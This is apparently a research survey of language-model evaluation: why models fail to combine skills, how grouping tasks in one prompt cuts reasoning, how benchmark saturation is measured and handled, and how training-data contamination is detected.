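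The researchers used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to split problems into steps and solve them. They then tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on problems about times and dates, school maths and harder competition maths. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B had almost the same overall score on the time problems (31.8% and 32.5%) but different weaknesses. One common type of time problem involves finding overlapping free time and counting the meeting slots in it. When every step but the last was already done, Qwen2.5-3B failed 23% of these problems and Granite-3.3-8B failed 8%.

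Fixing the earliest weak step was often not enough. Qwen2.5-7B solved 22% of these time problems when given the overlap, and 44% when given both the overlap and the number of slots.

Revealing steps also shortens the problem, so even a model with evenly spread random errors would do better. The model also gets a new attempt each time the tester reveals another step. To check how much of the improvement came from the revealed answers, An and colleagues replaced them with uninformative text on problems that models had solved with help. Accuracy dropped from 100% to about 12%, so extra attempts and changed wording explain only a small part of the improvement. The method still depends on how the larger model splits a problem. When a different model did the splitting, on average 3.7 of the five most common points of failure stayed the same.

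Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, went further and gave models the answers to all the intermediate steps, or milestones. They used 354 maths problems, for which GPT-5.4 Thinking had written the milestones. Each of six models had eight attempts at every milestone alone. Each model then had eight attempts at the full problem with no help, eight with the list of milestones, and eight with the milestones and their answers.

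On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every milestone at least once but never the full problem, even with all the milestone answers in the prompt. This result is less striking than it sounds because the researchers had kept only problems on which a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved the milestones but failed the full problem in an initial screening. The milestone tests also leave out the final step, which turns the intermediate results into the answer, because testing it would give the answer away. Some of the failures may therefore mean only that the final step is hard.

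The list of milestones did help with planning. Qwen3-8B had failed 38 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, when it tried them directly. With the list for the same problem, it solved 45% of them in at least one of eight attempts. With a list from a different problem, or with general advice to break the problem down, it solved 13%.

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that adding more examples of separate operations to a prompt usually lowered models' accuracy on tasks that combined two of them. They tested 12 open models, most of them now old, on simple word operations, such as replacing words with their opposites or swapping two words. Accuracy fell because the models often carried out only one of the two operations.

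### Several tasks in one prompt

In a chain of tasks, an early mistake can spoil every later step. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, October 2026) removed that effect by putting unrelated tasks into a single prompt. No task depends on another's answer, so if the tasks did not interfere with each other, a model would solve each one as often in the combined prompt as alone.

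For each model, the researchers kept only the tasks it solved alone in all three attempts. They measured solo accuracy again in separate runs, so that lucky selections would not inflate the starting point. Then they put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks into one prompt and graded every answer separately. They used eight sets of tasks, including integrals, school and competition maths, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. On GPQA-Diamond and the AIME problems they stopped at 10 tasks, because longer prompts would have exceeded the models' limits. They tested seven models that anyone can download, and Claude Opus 5.

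Accuracy fell on six of the eight sets. The exceptions were the sets of one-word factual questions and yes-or-no questions, which need little reasoning. On the full versions of these two sets, grouping tasks often raised accuracy. Length limits did not explain the losses elsewhere, because on most sets fewer than 1% of responses reached the limit.

The likelier cause is that the models reasoned less about each task. The researchers labelled every task and asked the model to name the label whenever it turned to that task, which let them count the reasoning tokens it spent on each one. If $T(1)$ is the number a task gets alone and $T(k)$ the number it gets in a prompt with $k$ tasks, then roughly

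$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} = k^{m}$$

The median of $m$ over the seven downloadable models and the different sets was −0.54. The fit varied by model, and $m$ ranged from −0.88 to −0.04. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the seven, the median was −0.15.

| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning per task at m = −0.54 | At m = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 55% | 85% |
| 6 | 38% | 76% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |
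| 20 | 20% | 64% |

Tasks that needed long reasoning did not lose a larger proportion of it than other tasks, but the cut harmed them more. Short tasks seem to get more reasoning than they need when a model works on them alone, so they can lose much of it without harm. Li and colleagues call a task fragile if a model solves it alone but tends to fail it when it is given alongside others. For a given model, the same tasks tended to be fragile at different values of $k$ (a correlation of 0.81), but different models mostly had different fragile tasks (0.24).

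To test whether shorter reasoning could cause the failures, the researchers gave the models one task at a time but cut off the reasoning at about the length it had when tasks were grouped. Accuracy fell most on the tasks that needed long reasoning, as it had in the groups. The overall loss was larger than in the groups, probably because the cut-off was abrupt, while a model that handles several tasks can plan a shorter answer. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show why models reason less about each task when tasks are grouped.

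The exponent of −0.54 does not describe Claude Opus 5. The researchers counted that model's total output but did not measure its reasoning per task. On GPQA-Diamond, Opus 5 produced 689 tokens per question when given questions one at a time and 564 when given six together, a drop of 18%. An exponent of −0.54 would imply a 62% drop in reasoning per question.

Li and colleagues report two figures for Opus 5's loss of accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. With questions in groups of 10, it lost about 7 points on those it had solved in all three attempts. With the full set in groups of six, it fell from 89.5% to 88.7%, a loss of 0.9 points before rounding, or less than two of the 196 questions. They do not reconcile the figures, but the tests used different sets of questions and different group sizes.

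The selected questions start near 100%, so their accuracy can hardly rise. The full set also contains questions that Opus 5 sometimes or always gets wrong alone. Accuracy on those has little room to fall and can rise, offsetting some of the losses. Opus 5 scores 89.5% alone, so the questions it reliably solves make up at most about nine tenths of the full set. If accuracy on them fell 7 points and accuracy on the rest stayed the same, accuracy on the full set would fall about 6 points. Gains on the other questions, the smaller groups, or both must account for the remaining difference.

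The 7-point figure is the relevant one for judging whether a model keeps an ability it shows on single questions when those questions are asked alongside others. Someone who plans to submit mixed questions in batches of six should expect a loss closer to 0.9 points.

When given the full GPQA-Diamond set in groups of six questions, the downloadable models lost more accuracy, from 4.0 points for Qwen3.8 27B to 25.5 points for an older 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers could avoid most of these losses by putting fragile tasks into small groups and the rest into large ones. Across all sets except the AIME problems, this used 43% fewer tokens than solving every task alone, with no loss of accuracy. They suspect that the same shortening affects agents whose working material grows over a long job, but they tested only independent tasks.

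### When the test causes the failure

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 moves for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that these models face a fundamental barrier once problems become complex enough.

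Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus as a co-author. The Apple test required the models to write out every move, and Lawsen pointed out that the complete lists for the largest puzzles did not fit within the models' output limits. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. The test also included a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the grader counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, and their programs were correct.

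Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke, but the river puzzles really are unsolvable, so scores on them don't measure the models' ability. The output limit is a weaker explanation for the failures. On the ten-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move after about 100 of the 1,023 moves, long before it ran out of space. It also failed a river puzzle with three pairs that can be solved in 11 moves. Writing a program instead of listing the moves shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out thousands of steps without a mistake.

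The sudden collapse does not require a barrier either. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects an error would solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2%.

A failure on a whole task can be an artefact of the test, especially when the task is long, because longer answers are more likely to break a format rule or reach a length limit. The audio tests in *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* show how large a formatting effect can be. Step-by-step prompting raised the maths accuracy of one model, MiniCPM-o, by 41.7 points when the grader accepted only answers inside the required tags. The prompting barely changed accuracy when another language model extracted the answers, which suggests that it had mainly got the model to use the tags.

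Grading errors also account for part of Wang and colleagues' result. They had GPT-5.5 review the problems on which a model solved every milestone but not the whole problem, and it flagged 22% to 29% of them, depending on the model, as grader or answer-format errors. Some correct answers were in a form that the grading program could not read, and some reference answers were wrong. Without the flagged problems, the share of such failures falls from 33–48% to 24–37%.

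The researchers then gave a similar model, Qwen3-8B, 18 problems that they had earlier classified by hand as genuine failures to combine steps, along with all the milestone answers. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. Five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved each of the two milestones separately in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times, even when given both answers. gpt-oss-20b solved that problem from the same material in six of eight attempts, so it was solvable.

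## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, models that scored almost the same on single school-maths problems differed clearly on pairs of linked problems. Many benchmarks end up barely separating models, as the single problems did.

One example is GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test with 198 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answer 65% of them correctly, and skilled non-experts with web access answer 34%. GPT-6 Astra led that page's ranking in October 2026 with 96.3%. Vals AI's September ranking, *GPQA Diamond*, puts the first and fifth models at 95.45% and 93.94%, a gap of three questions. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

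### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when a statistical test can't separate the top models' scores and those scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated.

A stagnated benchmark can start to distinguish between models again. Its top models may all be stuck at 30% because they lack the same ability, and a new kind of model that has it can then pull ahead. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, an early version of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark.

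Models with equal scores well below the ceiling can also solve quite different sets of tasks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Senior SWE-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, at 34.7%. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that each model solved 33 tasks, but only 13 were solved by all three and 55 were solved by at least one.

Neither condition mentions human performance. GPQA-Diamond went on separating models long after the first of them had passed the experts' 65%.

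### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. They compute it from only the number of questions $n$ and the top five models' scores, written as fractions $s_1$ (the highest) to $s_5$.

The calculation starts by replacing $n$ with a much smaller effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

A benchmark with 2,500 questions therefore counts as if it had 50. The researchers did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated. The next step is the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models:

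$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range $R$, and the index is a function of $R$ alone:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. The paper sorts the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

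Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions and the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%. The effective sample size is 50. The two variance terms are $0.92 \times 0.08 = 0.0736$ and $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$, which sum to 0.1636. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The 2-point gap is 0.35 standard errors, so the index is $e^{-0.122}$, or about 0.88, which means the benchmark is highly saturated.

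### How far to trust the index

If all 2,500 questions count, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, the gap becomes 2.5 standard errors, and the index drops to about 0.002. The same calculation for two real benchmarks shows smaller but still large changes. The scores for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, come from the paper, and the GPQA-Diamond scores come from Vals AI.

| Benchmark | Questions | First and fifth scores | Index with $n^{0.5}$ | Index with $n$ |
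|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2,500 | 92% and 90% | 0.88 (high) | 0.002 (very low) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2% and 98.2% | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 95.45% and 93.94% | 0.97 (very high) | 0.64 (moderate) |

Both settings give some odd results. With the full sample size, MATH-500 has low saturation, although its best model fails only four problems and its fifth-best fails nine. With the reduced size, a 2-point gap on 2,500 questions looks like noise, although an ordinary significance test would detect it. The square root is a practical compromise and doesn't come from statistical theory.

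Akhtar and colleagues ran their own check on all 60 benchmarks in their study. When they switched from the reduced sample size to the full one, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. They report that most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin, though MATH-500 and the invented example both move further. Using the third-best model in place of the fifth also gave a rank correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% of benchmarks kept their bin. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare how saturated benchmarks are, but a count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the settings.

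The paper also has a separate rule that treats the top models as statistically alike if the gap is at most 1.96 standard errors, and this can contradict the index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart. The index is 0.22, and the paper describes the models as well separated. But the standard error with the reduced sample size is 9.3 points, so under the rule any gap up to about 18 points counts as a tie.

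A bigger problem is that the index measures only the first of the two conditions for saturation. The researchers rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling, so they use the highest score so far, which puts the top model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly, has an index of 0.99 with a top score of about 79%, which the paper suggests is stagnation. For GPQA-Diamond, the paper lists late-2025 scores from 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 questions, those scores give an index of 0.88, but the best score has since risen by more than eight points.

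A plateau below 100% may also be permanent. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to benchmarks for code, maths, question answering and writing. The highly saturated maths benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Nearly all the writing benchmarks were highly saturated too, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that creative writing has a ceiling below 100% because the best answer depends on readers' tastes, which the prompt doesn't contain. The scores fit that explanation, but scores from a single point in time would look the same if progress had only stagnated.

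### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues collected text-only benchmarks from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers, and took the scores from public rankings. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, so the 29 include some benchmarks on which models could still score higher.

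In a regression that included all the benchmark properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age was modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. The researchers suspect that developers repeatedly tune their models to the same fixed benchmarks, although they say their data can't establish the cause. A simpler possibility is that older benchmarks were designed to challenge weaker models.

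The index gets smaller as $n$ grows even if the scores stay the same, so the effect of size is partly built into the formula. With scores of 92% and 90%, the index is 0.95 for 500 questions, 0.88 for 2,500 and 0.78 for 10,000. More questions do make the comparison more precise, but the regression would find some effect of size regardless of how the models scored.

The study found no sign that keeping the test questions private protects a benchmark from saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so one more or one fewer saturated benchmark would change the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The paper's advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sensible, but four benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Secrecy is also meant to prevent contamination.

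Other results come from larger groups of benchmarks. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options saturated about as often as the 31 with free-form answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

### The 80% rule

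Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a much simpler definition, counting a benchmark as saturated once a model scores at least 80% on it. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. Models from at least one of the companies had reached 80% on 27 of them, most of which tested maths, general knowledge, reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning. Models had reached 80% on fewer of the coding and tool-use benchmarks.

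Of the 25 benchmarks that no model had passed, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. Ten of the unpassed benchmarks were therefore from before 2025, and at most 27 of the passed ones could be, so at least 27% of the benchmarks from before 2025 remained unpassed. Deveci and Ataman's own numbers therefore don't support their conclusion that models have passed nearly all of these older benchmarks.

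The 80% rule is easy to apply because it needs only one score, but it doesn't measure whether a benchmark separates models. If the top five models score 99%, 95%, 91%, 86% and 81% on a large test, the benchmark ranks them clearly and still counts as saturated. LiveBench, at about 79%, falls just short of the threshold even though its top models are nearly tied.

A variant is based on all the models in a comparison. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models score above 80%. The study tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short message. On SNIPS, which has only seven possible answers, 32 of the models scored above 80%, including BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% there but did very badly on the other tests. This version is useful for choosing among many small models, while the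 index describes competition among the strongest.

### Retiring or enlarging the test

Deveci and Ataman observed that AI companies often stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this can prevent direct comparisons. Indian models have their best results on MATH-500 and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, but the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 contain no scores for either benchmark. A missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a company may also leave out a benchmark for cost or marketing reasons.

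A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are flawed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model fixes a problem in real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found that 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. If all 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. Because of these flaws and contamination, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro.

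Enlarging a benchmark makes small differences easier to detect. GPQA-Diamond would need about 1,700 questions instead of 198 to separate the first and fifth models in Vals AI's ranking by 1.96 standard errors. The new questions would have to be as hard as the old ones, because questions that every top model answers correctly don't help tell those models apart. Adding such questions is expensive for a benchmark like GPQA, where several experts had to check each one.

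### Making the test harder

The usual response to saturation is a harder successor. MMLU-Pro, for example, has ten answer options per question and needs more reasoning than MMLU. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 harder command-line tasks, whereas version 2.1 kept the same number of tasks as version 2.0 and fixed faulty instructions and environments. Models often score much lower on a successor at first, but the drop may not last. The paper introducing ARC-AGI-3 dates from March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on the benchmark that September.

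In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host estimates that most benchmarks now saturate within months and good ones within a year or two, and that new ones can cost millions of dollars. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, is more optimistic, noting that GPQA, released in late 2023 before current reasoning models, lasted about two years. He suggests releasing a few hard tasks early to see whether models can already do them, before spending months on a full set.

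Another approach is to choose a kind of task whose difficulty can grow almost without limit. Tom Adamczewski, also of Epoch AI, is developing MirrorCode, in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run any number of times. The programs could range from ten lines of code to tens of millions. Many of the early tasks were saturated before the benchmark's release. At the time of the recording, agents had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines but not one of about 100,000.

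Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the traditional recipe for reasoning benchmarks no longer works. The recipe called for text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours, better than AI. The essay, published in May, suggests dropping at least one of these requirements:

- A benchmark can include images. Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%.
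- Tasks can take much longer, such as a series of strategy games or a very large software project.
- The output can be hard to grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for human ones.
- Tasks can go beyond what human experts can do. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses unsolved maths problems whose solutions a program can check.

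All four options take more time and money than the old method. Tasks that take longer or are harder to grade tend to be closer to real work, so a high score on them is more informative.

### Refreshing the questions

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions over time, mainly so that models can't have seen the answers in training, but this doesn't keep the models' scores apart. LiveCodeBench, which collects new problems from programming competitions, has an index of 0.77, and LiveBench has 0.99. If the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, models that could answer the old ones will answer these too. Changing the questions or the grading also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

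### Measuring something else with the same test

Nitya Nadgir, Sayash Kapoor and others have shown how much researchers can still learn from a saturated benchmark. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper. In its hardest version, the agent gets the paper's code, data and a short description file. It must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. When the benchmark came out, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks.

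The benchmark's developers declared it solved in December 2025, in the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, though a few days earlier it had seemed to have plenty of room left. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the developers' own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini got 78% from the same model with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The score rose to 95% after the developers corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible. They note that many of the grading errors were hard to find until agents were good enough to solve tasks in unexpected but correct ways.

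Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues published a corrected version with 39 tasks, 10 of them new, in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (June 2026). They had found errors in 15 of the old tasks, and 20 tasks that allowed a shortcut. The corrected version was also saturated, with the best agent solving all 39 tasks and several others missing only one.

Twelve agents were also tested on 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, to see whether the high scores would carry over to other fields. All the agents scored between 84% and 100%, so their ability did not collapse outside the original fields. But the lowest-scoring agents solved 16 tasks and the highest-scoring solved all 19, a difference too small to be reliable on a test of this size. The test would probably look saturated even if the agents differed noticeably.

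Other measurements on the corrected benchmark did show differences:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both solved 97.4% of the tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- **Reliability.** The researchers ran five agents five more times each. The more accurate agents also gave more consistent results. The agents passed 93% of the time on average, but when asked how confident they were, they gave an average of 32%, and their answers were no better than guessing at separating successes from failures.
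- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Yet the one perfect score came from Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent, so no scaffold is best for every model. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with two different scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

The recordings of the runs help explain the scaffold results. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it, and 68% of the time when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own. They chose the direct fix in 82% of cases with Codex CLI and 49% with CORE-Agent.

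Nadgir and colleagues also ran a randomised trial to see whether agents help people do this work. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person worked on ten papers, five with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI) and five without any AI, for 50 sessions in total. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person set it up.

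The trial measured speed but not correctness, because the researchers had no independently verified results to compare the reproductions with. The five participants had also co-written the paper and knew when they were using the agent, which could have influenced how they worked. Even so, a laboratory deciding whether to use an agent learns more from a twofold speed-up than from knowing that one model solved 38 tasks and another solved 39.

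### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark validly tests an ability, saturation near the ceiling means the best models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral in itself. Someone who needs papers reproduced benefits from having several agents that can do it, even if the benchmark can no longer rank them.

Burnham makes a similar argument in the podcast: "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a measured result. Adamczewski adds that people would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated, since nothing would then show what AI still can't do.

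It is hard to tell whether models have mastered a task or the test is flawed or narrow. A score near 100% is better evidence of mastery than a tie at 79%, and it helps if someone has examined the remaining failures, as the CORE-Bench team did. The tasks also have to resemble the real work. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes and asks for selected results, so its developers expect complete reproductions to be harder.

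Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful when a benchmark has known flaws, because people may believe that a question about AI's abilities has been settled. They warn that laws and regulations with fixed lists of benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this problem, since governments often can't update the lists as fast as the benchmarks go out of date.

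## When the answers are in the training data

Companies train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, and most benchmarks are on the internet too. If a benchmark's tasks or solutions get into a model's training data (contamination), the model may score well because it has memorized the answers. It can then come close to the maximum score without the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

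### How the answers get in

The simplest way for answers to enter the training data is as an exact copy. Someone posts the test questions with their answers, and a developer's crawler collects the page. Copies can also come in with datasets that developers assemble for the later stages of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of the datasets. Olmo's developers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, and have since fixed the error.

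Deleting exact copies of benchmark questions from the training data leaves other text that reveals the answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data (training text written by other models).

Coding benchmarks often take their tasks from the history of real software projects, so the solutions were public before the benchmark existed. A model can learn them from the project's code or release notes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, a set of 4,404 distinct coding requests made from the histories of 140 Python projects. Only one request is newer than the earliest training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) they checked.

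Training data can also contain nearly the same task in other words. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data includes a different function that does this. Spiesberger and colleagues call two tasks semantic duplicates if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. It is debatable whether all of this is contamination, because flattening a list is a standard exercise and a model that learned it from a tutorial has a real skill.

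### Skipping the steps

Leaked answers distort the scores of long tasks more than those of short ones. Suppose a model has seen the answers to a fraction $f$ of the tasks and always gets those right. If it solves the others with probability $s$, its score is $f + (1-f)s$, so the leak adds

$$f + (1-f)s - s = f(1-s)$$

If a model gets 98% of single steps right and 20% of the answers have leaked, its score on a single-step test rises from 98% to 98.4%. On 50-step jobs, its real success rate is 36%, but its score rises to 49% because it skips all 50 steps on the leaked jobs. Using the 49% to predict its success on 100-step jobs with the $p^n$ formula would give 24%, but the true figure is 13%.

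Having the answers in the training data matters most when the grader checks only a short final answer. The GSM8K problem about Janet's eggs takes three steps, but a model can get it right by remembering only the number 18. If the final product is a large program, the model has to remember much more.

A model can also skip part of a task, such as searching for the file that needs fixing, if it already knows the answer. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models descriptions of software bugs, without the code, and asked which file needed fixing. The highest accuracy was 76% on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, and 53% on tasks from other projects. But SWE-bench uses well-known projects, so a model may know their layout without having seen the particular bugs.

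### Ways to detect a leak

Developers can search their training data for runs of words that also appear in the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 with runs of 13 words. *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that this method requires access to all the training data and can miss rewording. Spiesberger and colleagues tested filters described by several AI companies on semantic duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Finding no matches therefore rules out most exact copies, but not paraphrases.

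Some benchmark makers put a canary string in their files, a unique run of characters that marks them as test material. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how developers can filter out pages that contain the string and testers can look for signs of it in a model's output. A model that reproduces the string has almost certainly seen a marked file, though not necessarily the answers. A model may also have trained on unmarked material, such as a copy of the tasks without the string or, if the benchmark uses old bug fixes, the original fixes.

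Other methods rely on models usually assigning higher probabilities to text they have seen before. These methods need access to those probabilities, which aren't available for most models offered only through a company's interface, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). That paper proposes running the same task in separate sessions instead, on the theory that a memorised solution will come out the same each time. But solutions to a small bug with one obvious fix would also match, even if the model hadn't memorised them.

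Further training can make contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on test questions with worked answers. Several of the ten detection methods they tested could tell which questions the models had seen. After further training with reinforcement learning, all ten methods did worse, although the models still benefited from having seen the questions.

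A recall probe tests whether a model can produce something it could only know from the test material. Yiwei Qin and colleagues used one in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) on four base models, which are models that have had only the initial stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in their original order, with the answers. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, along with the reference solutions, and copied a typo ("examble").

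An exact match between a model's output and a benchmark's text is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one sentence can often work out the other. The lack of a match proves little, because a model may have memorized an answer without reproducing it.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether agents knew the rules of tests they couldn't see. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions. On 34 of 66 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on six. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the tests check. When the models worked on the tasks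 normally, such rules appeared on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and on one for K3. The counts are approximate because another model made them.

That kind of screening can give false alarms. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents tried to rebuild biological AI tools from scientific papers, and a judge model looked for details the agents must have remembered from training. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive evidence in 17. But it flagged more attempts when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had only the abstract (10 of 36), so some of the "remembered" details probably came from the paper.

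Testers can also write new tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's and compare the scores. The best-known example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of school-maths problems modelled on GSM8K. Hugh Zhang and colleagues, who made it, found that some models scored lower on it than on GSM8K. The more recent MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 software tasks. In a replication by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

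A drop of that size shows that the original score doesn't carry over to similar tasks, but the changed tasks may be harder. Developers can also tune a model to a style of task without training on the test itself. Finding no drop is informative too, as when Hosseini and colleagues changed the numbers in GSM8K problems.

The last method compares tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff. A model can't have seen the solution to a bug that nobody had fixed before its cutoff. If it does much better on the older tasks, it may be remembering them, though the newer ones may be harder. The comparison also stops working as new models come out with later cutoffs. It was never possible for BOBA-Bench because nearly all of its requests are too old.

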